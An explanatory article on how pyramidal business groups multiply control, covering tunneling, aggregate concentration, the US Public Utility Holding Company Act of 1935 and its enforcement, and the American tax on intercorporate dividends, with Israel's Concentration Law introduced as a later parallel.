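# Laws that dismantled pyramidal business groups in the United States and Israel

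## What a pyramidal business group is and how it multiplies control

A pyramidal business group, or pyramid, is a chain of companies in which each owns a controlling stake in the next and outside investors own the rest. Whoever controls the top company therefore controls all the companies below it, having paid for only a fraction of them. Such groups are common. Morck (2003), in *Why Some Double Taxation Might Make Sense*, checked the ten largest businesses in each of 33 countries and found corporate groups of some kind among them in every country except the United States and the United Kingdom.

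The American exception is fairly recent. In the early 1930s some twenty groups controlled more than half of all non-financial corporate assets in the United States, according to *Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups* (Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh, 2020). Starting in 1935, Congress passed laws against these groups, including the Public Utility Holding Company Act (the 1935 Act), which restricted pyramids in electricity and gas. In December 2013 Israel passed the Law for Promotion of Competition and Reduction of Concentration (the Concentration Law), which restricts pyramids across the whole economy. *A Description and Analysis of the Implementation of the Concentration Law* (Botosh, 2020), a review for the Israeli parliament, names the American laws of the 1930s as the only precedent for the Israeli one. The American occupation of Japan also broke up pyramids after 1945,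 but by confiscating the shares.

### The arithmetic of control

The simplest pyramid is a straight line:

Family → 51% of A → 51% of B → 51% of C → 51% of D

Each company is one tier of the pyramid, although Israeli law counts only some companies as tiers. A, at the top, is the apex firm. With 51% of the votes in A, the family chooses A's board. A's board casts A's 51% of the votes in B and so chooses B's board. The same happens at each tier down to D, so the family ultimately chooses D's board too. The power to direct a company is called control rights.

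Profits follow a different rule. When D pays out a dollar, 49 cents go to D's outside shareholders and 51 cents to C. If C passes its 51 cents on, its own outside shareholders take 49% of that, and the same happens at B and at A. The family's cash-flow rights, meaning its share of a company's profits after every link has taken its cut, are the product of all the stakes above that company:

share at tier *n* = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

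With every stake at 51%, the family receives 51% of A's profits, 26% of B's, 13.3% of C's and 6.8% of D's. At a seventh tier, the depth of the tallest Israeli pyramid, it would receive 0.9%. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) point out in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* that a controller can bring this share as close to zero as desired by adding tiers, without losing control of any company in the group. The gap between control rights and cash-flow rights is called the wedge.

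Real pyramids also branch, which multiplies the assets under control. Morck imagines a family firm that owns 51% of two companies, each of which owns 51% of two more, down to a sixth tier of 64 companies. If each of the 126 companies has $1 billion of factories and other real assets, the family controls $126 billion of assets through a stake that costs it $6.43 billion.

In Korea, where family groups still dominate, owner families directly hold an average of 3.5% of the shares in their groups, while the families, their affiliates (the companies in the group) and other insiders together hold 61.4%, according to a September 2026 news report, *대기업 총수일가 지분 3.5%인데 내부지분율 61.4%* (김, 2026). The 3.5% figure somewhat exaggerates the gap between the families' control and their share of profits, because they also receive profits indirectly through the affiliates.

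If a law allowed only two tiers, a family relying on 51% stakes would have a share of at least 26% in every company. To control Morck's 126 companies, it would have to place 125 of them directly under A, and its stake would then cost about $33 billion, five times as much as before. But a family that has or can borrow $33 billion may still run all 126, because the law doesn't limit the number of companies in a tier.

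The controlling stakes can also vary in size. Outside shareholders are scattered and seldom vote together, so a stake well below half the votes is often enough for control. Bebchuk and colleagues give the example of the Li Ka-shing family of Hong Kong, which held 35% of a company that held 44% of the group's main operating business. With only two tiers, the family's share of that business's profits was 15.4%. Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that in Korean groups organised under a holding company (a company whose main business is owning controlling shares in others), the controlling shareholders own on average 24.8% of the holding company.

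Shares with unequal votes can widen the gap between control and ownership much further. In figures from 1990 that Bebchuk and colleagues cite, trusts of Sweden's Wallenberg family held about 20% of the equity in their holding company, Investor. Investor in turn held under 7% of the equity in the appliance maker Electrolux, but about 95% of the votes. Multiplying the two equity stakes gives the family less than 1.4% of Electrolux's profits, a smaller share than it would receive at the sixth tier of a chain of 51% stakes. Companies can also widen the gap by owning shares in each other. If two companies each hold 40% of the other, a controller with 11% of each commands a majority in both and collects about 18% of the profits.

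### What the wedge does to outside shareholders and to investment

A controller with a small share in one company and a large share in another gains by moving value from the first to the second. Economists call this tunneling. Suppose that D, in the straight chain described earlier, sells A a building worth $100 million for $60 million. D loses $40 million and A gains the same amount. The family bears 6.8% of D's loss, or $2.7 million, and receives 51% of A's gain, or $20.4 million, for a net gain of $17.7 million. A's outside shareholders have a net gain of $17 million. The outside shareholders of B, C and D lose a combined $34.7 million, and they had too few votes to stop the sale.

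Besides cheap sales, the methods include inflated management fees and business dealings that load the public companies with debt, according to Botosh. Morck notes that in many countries such transfers are legal if their only purpose is to keep money from outside investors.

It is harder to establish how often tunneling happens, because a rigged sale looks much like an ordinary one. The Korea Times' *Internal trading by top 10 chaebols account for 70% of disclosed transactions* (2025) put transactions between affiliates of Korea's ten largest family groups at 193 trillion won ($131 billion), but most of these may be honest sales of parts and services. Morck cites several studies of East Asian and European pyramids that found unusually low incomes and dividends in companies near the bottom. Tunneling would produce that pattern, but so would routinely placing weaker ventures at the bottom. Researchers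 who examined one tall pyramid, Canada's sixteen-tier Hees-Edper group, found no sign of poor governance.

A wedge can also waste capital without any transfer between companies. Bebchuk and colleagues consider a controller who must choose between two projects. The worse one brings the controller a private benefit, such as prestige or business for a relative, that the better one does not. The controller receives the whole of the private benefit but only a fraction *a* of everything else, and so picks the worse project whenever

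value of better project − value of worse project < ((1 − *a*) / *a*) × extra private benefit

Let the private benefit equal 3% of the worse project's value. A controller with half the cash-flow rights will pass up the better project only if its advantage is under 3%. With a tenth of the rights, the controller passes it up unless the advantage exceeds 27%. Applied to the chain of 51% stakes, the formula gives these thresholds:

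| Tier | Family's share of profits | Advantage the better project needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 26% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 20% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 41% |
| 7 | 0.9% | 331% |

The damage grows much faster than the number of tiers, which is the best argument for cutting the deepest tiers first. For the same reason, controllers are reluctant to shrink their companies. A controller who holds a tenth of the cash-flow rights, and who gets personal benefits worth 5% of a division's value from running it, will refuse any offer less than 45% above that value. A takeover could remove a manager who behaved like this in a company with scattered owners, but nobody can outvote the family in a pyramid. Morck therefore describes companies low in the chain as having a controller who has little money at stake and cannot be removed.

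These are upper limits, since the formula assumes that nothing restrains the controller. Bebchuk and colleagues name two restraints. A family that wants to sell more shares later needs a reputation for fair dealing, and courts may protect minority shareholders. The evidence suggests that these restraints reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Separating the Impact of Dual Class Shares, Pyramids and Cross-ownership* (Bennedsen and Nielsen, 2004) studied more than 4,000 listed companies in 14 Western European countries and found that those with a wedge had lower market values, though the effect was weaker where the law protected investors better. The loss in value was larger for shares with unequal votes than for pyramids. This is a problem for a law that limits only tiers, because a controller who loses a tier may turn to unequal votes instead.

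### Aggregate concentration

The remaining harm affects people who own no shares in the group. It comes from aggregate concentration, the share of a whole economy, rather than of one market, that a few controllers hold. Botosh reports that 24 groups controlled 136 of Israel's 596 listed companies in 2010, and that those 136 made up about 68% of the stock market's value.

Groups of this size compete with one another in many industries, which can make them cautious about cutting prices. A group that cuts prices in food retailing may face retaliation in mobile telephony, so price competition stays weak in both markets. Gal and Cheng (2016), in *Aggregate Concentration*, add that a price war against one newcomer is more profitable for a large group because it also deters potential rivals in the group's other markets. Innovation can suffer too, since, as Morck points out, a family cares whether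 a new product ruins an old company it owns, while an independent inventor doesn't. If the group also owns a bank or an insurer, its competitors may have to ask it for credit.

Business groups can also gain political influence. Gal and Cheng describe groups that lobby for protection and spend the resulting profits on more lobbying, regulators who hope for a job with the companies they regulate, and newspapers that depend on a group's advertising. A government may also rescue a group because too many jobs and savings depend on it. Such influence is much harder to measure than a wedge and does not require one. A family that owned every share of 136 companies would have no outside shareholders to exploit but would have just as much political power. Laws against pyramids limit this power indirectly, by making it more expensive to assemble.

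### The case for groups

The main defence of business groups is that they make up for markets that work badly. Where banks are poor judges of borrowers, courts are slow and few investors trust companies they don't know, a new company may be unable to raise outside money at a reasonable price. A group can finance it from the profits of its other companies, lend it experienced managers and supply it with parts without relying on a court to enforce the contract. The controlling family's reputation also reassures investors where legal protection is weak. The Korea Herald's *FTC chief acknowledges role of conglomerates in economic growth* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the head of Korea's Fair Trade Commission, which polices the country's groups, acknowledged before parliament that they had contributed to the country's economic growth.

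In *A Theory of Pyramidal Ownership and Family Business Groups*, Almeida and Wolfenzon explain pyramids as a way to finance new companies, without assuming that families want extra votes for little money. A family that founds a new company through one it already controls can use all of the older company's retained profits, including the outside shareholders' portion. This is attractive when raising outside money costs more than using retained profits and the family expects to divert much of the new company's earnings. Both conditions are likely where the law protects investors poorly, so this explanation also links pyramids to weak institutions.

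The benefit therefore shrinks as banks, stock markets and courts improve. A promising company can then raise money on its own, and the group's internal financing becomes a way for mediocre affiliates to avoid competing for outside money. Hamdani and colleagues observe that the controller's private benefits don't shrink at the same pace, and conclude that groups rarely dissolve on their own. This defence of groups was weak in Israel from the start, since many Israeli groups formed in the 1990s, when the country already had a developed economy. An Israeli study that Gal and Cheng cite found that group companies usually grew more slowly and earned less than independent ones but were more likely to survive. One advantage does remain in rich countries, where a large group has the money and experience to enter a market whose barriers keep smaller firms out.

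### Why antitrust law does not reach aggregate concentration

Under antitrust law, regulators and courts define a market and then assess whether a firm dominates it. A group with 15% of the sales in each of thirty markets dominates none of them, so investigating each market separately would reveal nothing wrong. The law also applies mainly to events such as mergers, price-fixing agreements and abuses of a dominant position, so regulators have little basis to act against a group that grew through lawful purchases decades ago. Two groups that stay out of each other's markets without discussing it have usually broken no rule.

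Gal and Cheng surveyed 35 competition authorities to see how far this held in practice. Sixteen said their economies suffered from high aggregate concentration. Only five had a competition law that specifically addresses it, and only five had ever considered it when reviewing a merger. By contrast, Korea, which was not among the 35, has a competition law that devotes a full chapter largely to its family groups. President Franklin Roosevelt had already told Congress in 1938 that the existing antitrust laws were inadequate against concentrated private power.

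### What a lawmaker can change

A lawmaker who wants to go beyond antitrust has four main tools, which act on different parts of the problem. Three of them change who controls what. A tier limit, a legal maximum on the number of tiers, removes the bottom of the chain, where the wedge between control and ownership is widest. A tax on intercorporate dividends, which a company pays to another company that owns its shares, applies at each tier and makes long chains costly without forbidding them. Separating finance from industry stops a group from using its own bank or insurer to fund its affiliates and withhold funding from their rivals.

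Stronger rights for minority shareholders restrain how a group behaves without breaking it up. The committee that proposed Israel's reforms wanted special governance rules for what it called "gap companies", in which a shareholder with a small stake casts a large share of the votes, the business newspaper Globes reported. Strengthening minority rights is the most direct answer to tunneling, but it does little about aggregate concentration and requires officials to watch a great many companies. Korea's rules against owner families diverting profits covered 1,047 companies in September 2026, according to 김 (2026), *대기업집단 사익편취 규제대상 1047개*. Korea relied mainly on governance reforms after its financial crisis of 1997–98, and Hamdani and colleagues found that two decades later its largest groups had grown relative to the economy. Israel combined several tools. According to the OECD, its reforms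 strengthened minority shareholders, curbed the size of groups and restricted which businesses one group may hold together.

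## Limiting tiers in one industry: the US Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935

The American tier limit applied only to electricity and gas, part of the sector that pyramids dominated most. Local entrepreneurs had founded power companies to serve single cities, and many later sold them to larger groups. By 1930, nineteen groups controlled 90% of the country's generating companies, according to *The Great Pyramids of America* (Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, 2013). Three groups produced 44.5% of the electricity, according to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress chose the SEC, the federal agency that regulates American securities markets, to enforce the 1935 Act.

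A small-town utility that joined a group gained benefits such as experienced managers and cheaper capital. But groups also bought utilities scattered across the country at a time when long-distance power transmission was uneconomical, so many of these companies had little to gain from common ownership.

State regulators set a utility's prices to cover its costs plus a fixed rate of profit, but in most states they had no authority over the holding company above it. A holding company could therefore overcharge its own utility for engineering or management, a form of tunneling in which the customers of a monopoly bore much of the loss. The Federal Trade Commission, which studied the industry for seven years and published 101 volumes on it, found that some holding companies made profits of 50% to more than 300% of the cost of such services.

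### How a small investment controlled a large group

In a simple chain of 51% stakes, every dollar invested in a company carries a vote. American utility groups instead raised most of their money without giving investors votes, by selling bonds and preferred stock to the public. Preferred stock pays a fixed dividend before common shareholders receive anything, and it usually carried no vote.

Suppose a utility raises three quarters of its capital this way. A majority of its votes then costs 51% of the remaining quarter, or 12.75% of its capital. If a holding company with the same mix of financing buys that majority, an investor can control both companies with a stake equal to 1.6% of the utility's capital. A second holding company on top reduces that to 0.2%. According to the SEC history, in 1931 there were five groups in which the holders of common stock worth less than 1% of the group's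 assets controlled the whole group.

One of the largest groups was Electric Bond and Share, which ran utilities in 32 states and 12 foreign countries from its headquarters in New York. Between it and the operating companies stood a tier of subholding companies, which are holding companies in the middle of a chain. In *American Power & Light Co. v. SEC*, a Supreme Court ruling of 1946, Justice Murphy gave the figures for two of them:

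| | American Power & Light | Electric Power & Light |
|---|---|---|
| Bond and Share's share of the votes | 20.7% | 46.8% |
| Book value of that stake | about $10 million | $17.5 million |
| Total capital of the subholding company | $270 million | $192 million |
| Companies below it | 21 | 22 |
| Total capital of those companies | $729 million | $654 million |
| Capital controlled per dollar invested | $73 | $37 |

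Half of the companies under Electric Power & Light were at least one tier below its direct subsidiaries. Until 1935 neither subholding company had an office or an employee. Bond and Share's staff kept both companies' books, managed their subsidiaries and represented them even in dealings with Bond and Share itself.

### The Insull collapse

Fixed payments at every tier magnified both profits and losses. For example, a utility might earn $6 million and owe $4.5 million of it to bondholders and preferred shareholders. That leaves $1.5 million for the common shareholders, of which a holding company with 51% of the common stock receives $765,000. The holding company owes three quarters of that, about $574,000, in interest to its own bondholders. If the utility's earnings fall by 10%, to $5.4 million, the holding company receives only $459,000, which is too little to pay its interest.

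The Chicago magnate Samuel Insull headed the third-largest utility group, which had borrowed heavily. Its companies supported one another financially, which defenders of business groups cite as an advantage. When the group began to collapse in 1931, this support dragged the companies down together. Kandel and colleagues write that the failure strengthened public hostility to big business.

Insull's group was one of many that failed. Between 1929 and 1936, 53 utility holding companies with $1.6 billion of publicly held securities went bankrupt, and another 23 defaulted on their interest. Many survivors stopped paying preferred dividends. At the end of 1938 the public held about $2 billion of preferred stock in registered holding companies, and more than half of it was in arrears, so those companies could not pay common shareholders anything until they had made up the missed dividends. These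 arrears later complicated the break-ups.

Hamdani and colleagues hold that the American limits on tiers and on the scope of groups were meant to reduce economic power, not to protect minority shareholders. The wording of the Act suggests a broader purpose. The first abuse listed in its opening section, in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (2004), is that investors could not obtain the information they needed to value a company. The list then includes overcharging between affiliates, obstruction of state regulators and control "exerted through disproportionately small investment".

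### Who had to register, and what counted as control

The Act required holding companies to register with the SEC by 1 December 1935. After that date an unregistered holding company could not lawfully do business across state lines, sell its securities through the mail, provide services to a utility, or keep its shares in a subsidiary that did any of these things. A company that registered had to file five years of accounts, its important contracts, and details of its directors' pay and dealings with the group.

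The Act presumed that any company was a holding company if it held, directly or indirectly, 10% or more of the votes in an electricity or gas utility or in another holding company. The threshold had to be low, because a majority-ownership test would have missed both of Bond and Share's stakes in the table.

A company could rebut the presumption by applying to the SEC and showing three things:

- It did not control a utility or holding company, alone or by arrangement with others.
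- It was not an intermediary through which somebody else exercised control.
- It did not have enough influence over management to make regulation necessary.

An application in good faith suspended the company's duties until the SEC ruled, unless the company had already registered. If the SEC granted the application, it could still demand regular reports and withdraw its decision when circumstances changed.

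After a hearing, the SEC could also declare anyone with a controlling influence over a utility to be a holding company, however few votes they held. This power extended to individuals, whom the 10% rule did not cover. An individual who personally held 60% of a utility's votes became a holding company in law only if the SEC issued an order, whereas a family partnership or business trust with the same stake became one automatically.

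Registration also brought rules on conduct. A registered holding company could not borrow from its own utilities, and the group's service companies had to supply those utilities at cost. The holding company also needed the SEC's approval to issue most securities or buy a stake in any business. These rules addressed tunneling directly and applied to groups that the SEC had not yet broken up.

The Act had large exemptions. The SEC had to exempt a holding company that did business mainly in one state, or that was itself mainly a utility operating in its home state and adjoining ones, unless the SEC found that the exemption would harm the public, investors or consumers. It also had to exempt companies that held utilities only temporarily or as a sideline to another business, and companies whose utilities were mostly abroad. Congress was chiefly concerned with groups that no single state could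 regulate.

### Section 11(b)(1): one connected system

A tier limit does not restrict how many companies a controller may hold side by side. The Act dealt with that separately in section 11(b)(1), which appears in the United States Code's *Simplification of holding company systems* (2001). That section required the SEC to limit each registered group to a single "integrated public-utility system" and to make the group sell or otherwise separate the rest.

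For electricity, this meant plants and lines that were physically connected, or could be, and that a company could run economically as one coordinated system within a single area or region. The system could not be so large that it lost the advantages of local management, efficient operation and effective regulation. The SEC was to judge whether a system was too large in light of the technology of the day, as the Act set no maximum in dollars, customers or miles. Gas companies had a similar test, and those that drew on a common source of gas could count as being in one region.

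A group could keep an additional system only if it met all three of these conditions:

- The additional system would lose substantial economies if it became independent.
- All the additional systems were in one state, in adjoining states or in a neighbouring foreign country.
- The combination was not too large for local management, efficient operation or effective regulation.

The group also had to give up businesses outside electricity and gas unless they were "reasonably incidental, or economically necessary or appropriate" to running the system. The SEC and the courts interpreted this to mean that a group could keep only businesses with a functional link to the utility. A group with properties from New Jersey to Oregon, like Bond and Share's, therefore had to shrink even if it removed every unnecessary tier.

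### Section 11(b)(2): how many tiers the Act allowed

Section 11(b)(2) contained a general standard and a specific limit. The specific limit, which lawyers called the great-grandfather clause, required a holding company to give up its position over any subsidiary that "itself has a subsidiary company which is a holding company". The effect is easier to see in a diagram:

Allowed: Holding company 1 → Holding company 2 → Utility

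Forbidden: Holding company 1 → Holding company 2 → Holding company 3 → Utility

In the second chain, company 1 has a subsidiary (company 2) whose subsidiary (company 3) is a holding company. Company 1 must therefore give up company 2, or the group must merge or dissolve one of the three. The Act thus allowed at most two tiers of holding companies above a utility, or three tiers including the utility.

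Some accounts give a different number of tiers. Kandel and colleagues write that the Act reduced the surviving utility pyramids to two tiers, but they count the companies directly below the apex firm as the first tier. Their two tiers and the apex firm make the same three-company chain.

The Act's definition of a holding company determined which owners counted as a tier. An individual at the top of the chain counted only if the SEC had declared that person a holding company. A utility that held 10% of the votes in another utility counted, because that stake made it a holding company as well as an operating business. Companies outside electricity and gas did not count at the bottom of the chain, so a utility could own a coal mine through several companies without breaching this clause, although section 11(b)(1) might require it to sell the mine.

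A group with three tiers could still have a very wide wedge between ownership and control. The earlier example, in which 0.2% of a utility's capital was enough to control it, had three tiers and would have complied with the clause. A limit on tiers alone would therefore have done little about groups that raised most of their money from bonds and preferred stock.

The general standard was therefore at least as important. It required the SEC to ensure that no company in the group "unduly or unnecessarily" complicated its structure or unfairly distributed voting power among investors. The SEC relied on this standard when it ordered American Power & Light and Electric Power & Light to dissolve. It found that the two companies did nothing useful for the companies below them and served mainly to give Bond and Share control over other people's money. Another part of the Act kept the problem from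 returning by requiring new securities to suit the issuing company's earning power and the group's capital structure.

Section 11(b)(2) was aimed at the holding companies above the operating utilities. The SEC could not use it to reorganise a company that was mainly an operating utility, except to make the distribution of votes fairer.

### How the SEC broke up United Light and Power

A break-up could begin with an order from the SEC or a plan from the company. The SEC had to give notice and hold a hearing before it issued an order, and the company then had a year to comply, with a possible extension of one more year. The SEC approved a company's plan if it was necessary to meet the requirements of section 11 and "fair and equitable" to the people it affected, and could then ask a federal court to enforce it. If a company resisted, the court could take possession of its assets and appoint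 the SEC as trustee.

United Light and Power, a registered holding company, headed a group of 24 other companies. Its main asset was all the common stock of United Light and Railways, a second holding company that controlled most of the group's operating companies. There were other subholding companies further down, which made the chain longer than the Act allowed.

The company's voting structure was even more lopsided than Bond and Share's. It had preferred stock and two classes of common stock, but only the class B common stock carried votes, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *In Re Securities and Exchange Commission* (1944). That class had a book value of about $4 million and controlled a group with nearly $500 million of capital and surplus.

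In 1940 the management proposed a plan that would have given the common shareholders 8.8% of the distribution. On 20 March 1941 the SEC found that the company violated the great-grandfather clause and ordered it to dissolve. The SEC considered 8.8% too generous, and on 5 April 1943 it approved an amended plan with 5.48% for the common shareholders. The company would transfer its debts and remaining assets to Railways, distribute its Railways shares to its own shareholders and then cease to exist. This would remove a tier without selling any power plants and make Railways the new apex firm.

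The difficult part was dividing the Railways shares. United Light and Power had 600,000 preferred shares. Its charter entitled their holders to $100 a share plus missed dividends in a liquidation, which came to $164.50 a share, or $98.7 million. The SEC put the book value of the Railways stock at $78 million by one method and $81.6 million by another. If the charter's liquidation terms applied, the common shareholders would get nothing.

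The SEC decided that the charter's liquidation terms did not apply, because the company was solvent and was dissolving only because Congress required it. It instead considered what each class of shareholder could have expected if the business had carried on. It estimated that $6.185 million a year would be available to United Light and Power's shareholders. The preferred dividend would take $3.6 million of this, leaving $2.585 million a year to pay off $38.7 million of missed dividends, so the common shareholders could have begun to receive dividends after about fifteen years. The SEC valued their claim at 5.48% of the total but conceded that no formula could prove the figure.

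| | Preferred shareholders | Common shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Railways shares received | 5 for each share | 1 for every 20 shares |
| Total Railways shares | 3,000,000 | 173,838 |
| Share of the distribution | 94.52% | 5.48% |
| Book value received per old share | $123–128 | $1.23–1.28 |

Each new Railways share carried one vote, so the plan also transferred control from the class B shareholders, who had held every vote, to the preferred shareholders. The preferred shareholders received 94.5% of the votes and the class B shareholders 1.7%.

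SEC commissioner Robert Healy dissented. He argued that "fair and equitable" had a settled meaning in bankruptcy law, where senior investors must receive full payment before junior ones get anything. Otis & Co., which had helped sell the preferred stock and still owned ten shares of it, took up his argument in court. The firm missed the deadline for objections, but the district judge agreed to hear its argument anyway (Leahy, 1943, *In Re United Light & Power Co*).

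Leahy approved the plan on 4 October 1943. He reasoned that bankruptcy law eliminates worthless claims in failed companies, but this company had not failed and its shareholders would continue as owners of Railways. He also noted that preferred shareholders had known of the proposal for more than two years and had not opposed it. The appeals court agreed in 1944.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the plan in *Otis & Co. v. Securities & Exchange Commission* on 29 January 1945. The Court accepted that preferred shareholders rank ahead of common ones, but held that the SEC should value their priority as it stood in a continuing business. Congress had not meant its reform to trigger rights that would otherwise have come due only if shareholders chose liquidation or creditors forced it.

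The preferred shareholders stood to gain at most about $7 more per share, or roughly $70 on Otis's ten shares. But the principle affected every group with preferred dividends in arrears, and a committee of preferred shareholders from another large group, Commonwealth & Southern, filed a brief against the plan. In 1949 the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that in a break-up under the Act, holders should receive what their securities were worth in a going business, rather than what the charter's liquidation terms specified.

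This approach made dissolution easier to carry out. Under the bankruptcy rule, common shareholders, who usually held the votes, would have had strong reason to fight a plan that wiped them out. Distributing shares also meant that the SEC did not have to find buyers for an entire industry at once. But the outcome depended on earnings forecasts, which investors could dispute in court.

### Seventeen years from enactment to completion

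Many holding companies refused to register while they challenged the Act in court. Electric Bond and Share fought the registration requirement up to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1938. Most holding companies registered that year, about three years after the date set in the Act. The Act required the SEC to start issuing break-up orders as soon as practicable after 1 January 1938, but the SEC could not examine the structure of a group that had not registered.

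Enforcement of section 11 sped up around 1940. In *Some Current Problems under the Public Utility Holding Company Act*, an address to a lawyers' convention, SEC official O'Brien (1941) said that "material progress" had come in the preceding year and a half. A group that lost before the SEC could still take its case through three levels of courts. United Light and Power did not appeal the order to dissolve, but the dispute over dividing its shares lasted until almost four years after the order.

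The validity of section 11 was in doubt until 1946, when the Supreme Court upheld section 11(b)(1), the requirement of a single system, in *North American Co. v. SEC*. Later that year, in *American Power & Light*, the Court upheld section 11(b)(2), which two subholding companies had challenged on several constitutional grounds.

The companies argued that Congress had no power to regulate their corporate structure. Murphy answered that the group depended on interstate business at every step, from selling securities to managing distant utilities, and that Congress could stop companies from using interstate commerce to spread the harm that pyramids caused. The companies also complained that phrases such as "unduly or unnecessarily complicate" gave the SEC unlimited discretion. Murphy found enough guidance in the Act's list of abuses and its other provisions, and held that the SEC could develop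 the standard case by case without first writing detailed rules.

The companies' third objection was that the law destroyed property. Murphy replied that Congress had weighed the interests of companies and investors against the danger of financial power "too big to permit the functioning of democratic institutions", and that the law did not necessarily take anything valuable without compensation. The companies had proposed less drastic plans that would have let them continue to exist, but the Court left the choice of remedy to the SEC, which could insist on dissolution.

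The vague standard in section 11(b)(2) led to years of litigation that a simple limit on the number of tiers might have avoided. But it also let the SEC remove companies that existed only to multiply control, whatever their position in the chain.

The SEC had largely finished reorganising the registered groups by 1952. Many holding companies remained, because those confined to one state or a few adjoining ones could stay exempt. Congress's audit office, the GAO (1977), estimated that just over 100 utility groups potentially fell under the Act and that the SEC regulated only 14 of them. It found that many of the exempt groups were similar in size and function to the regulated ones, and that the SEC had not checked whether their exemptions still served the public. In 1993 exempt holding companies held 57.6% of the assets of investor-owned electric utilities, against 18.9% for registered ones.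 Congress repealed the Act in 2005, freeing both kinds of company from its limits on structure (Congressional Research Service, *The Repeal of PUHCA 1935*, 2006).

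## Taxing dividends each time they pass between companies

The 1935 Act covered only electricity and gas. That year Congress began to tax dividends paid between companies, and this tax applied to other industries too.

A subsidiary pays dividends out of profits on which it has already paid corporate income tax. If its parent must pay tax on the dividend, and then passes the rest to its own parent, which pays again, the losses compound. With a tax of *t* on each payment, the amount left after *n* payments is

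original dividend × (1 − *t*)ⁿ

In the straight chain described earlier, money travels from D to A in three payments. Suppose that D sends up $100 meant for A, in addition to whatever the outside shareholders receive:

| Tax on each payment | Left at C | Left at B | Left at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $98.00 | $96.04 | $94.12 |
| 14% | $86.00 | $73.96 | $63.61 |

The family shares this cost with outside shareholders in the middle of the chain. C's outside shareholders receive D's profits after the tax has been charged once, and B's outside shareholders receive them after it has been charged twice. D pays its outside shareholders directly, so they avoid the tax. An investor who wants a share of D's profits is therefore better off buying shares in D than in C, which makes it harder for holding companies to raise money from the public.

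### The American tax from 1935

Congress had taxed dividends paid between companies once before, under the income tax of 1913, which treated them like any other income. Companies disliked this but tolerated it at a rate of 1%. When rates rose during the First World War, Congress granted partial relief in 1917 and a full exemption in 1918, as Bank recounts in *When We Taxed the Pyramids* (2013).

In June 1935, President Roosevelt asked Congress to bring the tax back. He also wanted large companies to pay a higher rate than small ones, and he said the dividend tax would keep large companies from avoiding that rate by splitting into small subsidiaries. A Yale business professor told Congress that a single tax return for the whole group would prevent this just as well. Robert Jackson, a government tax lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, was more open about the purpose, arguing that the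 tax would discourage "the multiplication of intermediate holding companies".

The House left the tax out of its bill. The Senate put it back, with 15% of each dividend taxable, and the two chambers settled on 10%. In 1936 Congress raised the taxable part to 15%. A company paid the ordinary corporate rate on that part and nothing on the rest, so the effective rate was

tax on the whole dividend = taxable part × corporate tax rate

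In 1935 this came to about 1.5%. It changed later mainly because the corporate rate did:

| Year | Taxable part of the dividend | Tax on the whole dividend |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 1936 | 15% | about 2% |
| 1938 | 15% | 2.5% |
| Early 1940s | 15% | up to 14% |
| 1963 | 15% | 7.8% |

The 14% figure comes from Botosh and is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If only 15% of a dividend was taxable, that part must have been taxed at about 93%. The wartime excess profits tax might explain such a rate, but the ordinary corporate tax cannot. Even at 52% in 1963, it took only 7.8% of the whole dividend. Most companies probably paid well under 14%.

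A 1935 estimate put the total burden on complex holding-company groups at 8% to 10%, assuming that 15% of each dividend would be taxable. A profitable group would notice this but could bear it. A tax agent for the retailer Sears, Roebuck told a conference in 1938 that no company would sell a profitable holding because of a 2.5% tax, and predicted that the government would have to raise the rate to achieve its aim. Roosevelt asked for an increase that year. Historians disagree about how much the tax contributed to the end of American pyramids, and *The Corporate Pyramid Fable* (Bank and Cheffins, 2010) rejects the idea that it quickly dismantled them.

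### Consolidated returns and the exemption for large stakes

The dividend tax followed an attack on the consolidated tax return, which treats a group of companies as one taxpayer. On such a return, one company's losses reduce the tax on another's profits, and dividends paid within the group don't count as income.

*How to Eliminate Pyramidal Business Groups* (Morck 2004) quotes Jackson's testimony on how utility groups used these returns. One group of about 270 companies reported that it owed no tax for any year from 1929 to 1933, while reporting healthier profits to its shareholders. The tax authorities' 108 field agents had spent a total of 11,488 days on the audit and were still far from finished. Some holding companies also charged each of their utilities the income tax it would have owed if it had filed separately, used the consolidated return to eliminate the tax, and kept the money.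 One collected more than $1.5 million this way between 1926 and 1929.

In 1932 Congress began to charge groups an extra tax for filing consolidated returns, and in 1934 it abolished the returns for nearly all companies except railroads. The Senate approved the abolition by 40 votes to 37 but voted 39 to 33 to keep the exemption for intercorporate dividends. So for a year, groups could not offset one company's losses against another's profits but could still pass dividends up the chain tax-free.

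Abolishing consolidated returns had little effect on the typical pyramid. A group could include in its return only companies in which it owned at least 95%, and Morck concludes that most large pyramids probably could not file one because they had many outside shareholders. The dividend tax had no such threshold, so it applied even to chains of 51% stakes.

At first the tax also applied to dividends from wholly owned subsidiaries. A parent outside the railroad industry could avoid it only by selling the subsidiary or merging it into itself. Congress made merging cheaper by cutting the capital gains tax on it. Before 1935, a parent that liquidated a subsidiary and took over its assets could owe this tax on the increase in their value. The Revenue Act of 1935 removed the tax when the subsidiary transferred property, and the 1936 Act extended the relief to other forms of payment.

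Congress brought back consolidated returns in 1942, with a 2% penalty tax on groups that used them. A parent that owned at least 95% of a subsidiary could then file a consolidated return and receive the subsidiary's dividends free of the intercorporate tax. In 1964 Congress dropped the penalty and let parents that owned at least 80% claim a full exemption without a consolidated return, although they had to give up other tax advantages.

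Kandel and colleagues give a different threshold, writing that a parent escaped the tax if it owned more than 85% of the subsidiary, and Botosh dates that exemption to 1942. Bank's history of the legislation supports a threshold of 95% from 1942 and 80% from 1964. The confusion may have begun because a parent with a smaller stake could receive 85% of a dividend tax-free in those years.

### Buying the rest of a subsidiary or selling it

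Once large stakes were exempt, a group that wanted to stop paying the tax had to either buy out nearly all of the outside shareholders in each subsidiary or sell its own stake.

Both reduce the gap between control and ownership. If the family keeps its 51% of A, while A, B and C each raise their stake in the company below them to 95%, the family's share of D's profits rises from 6.8% to 43.7%. With stakes of 80%, the present threshold, it rises to 26.1%.

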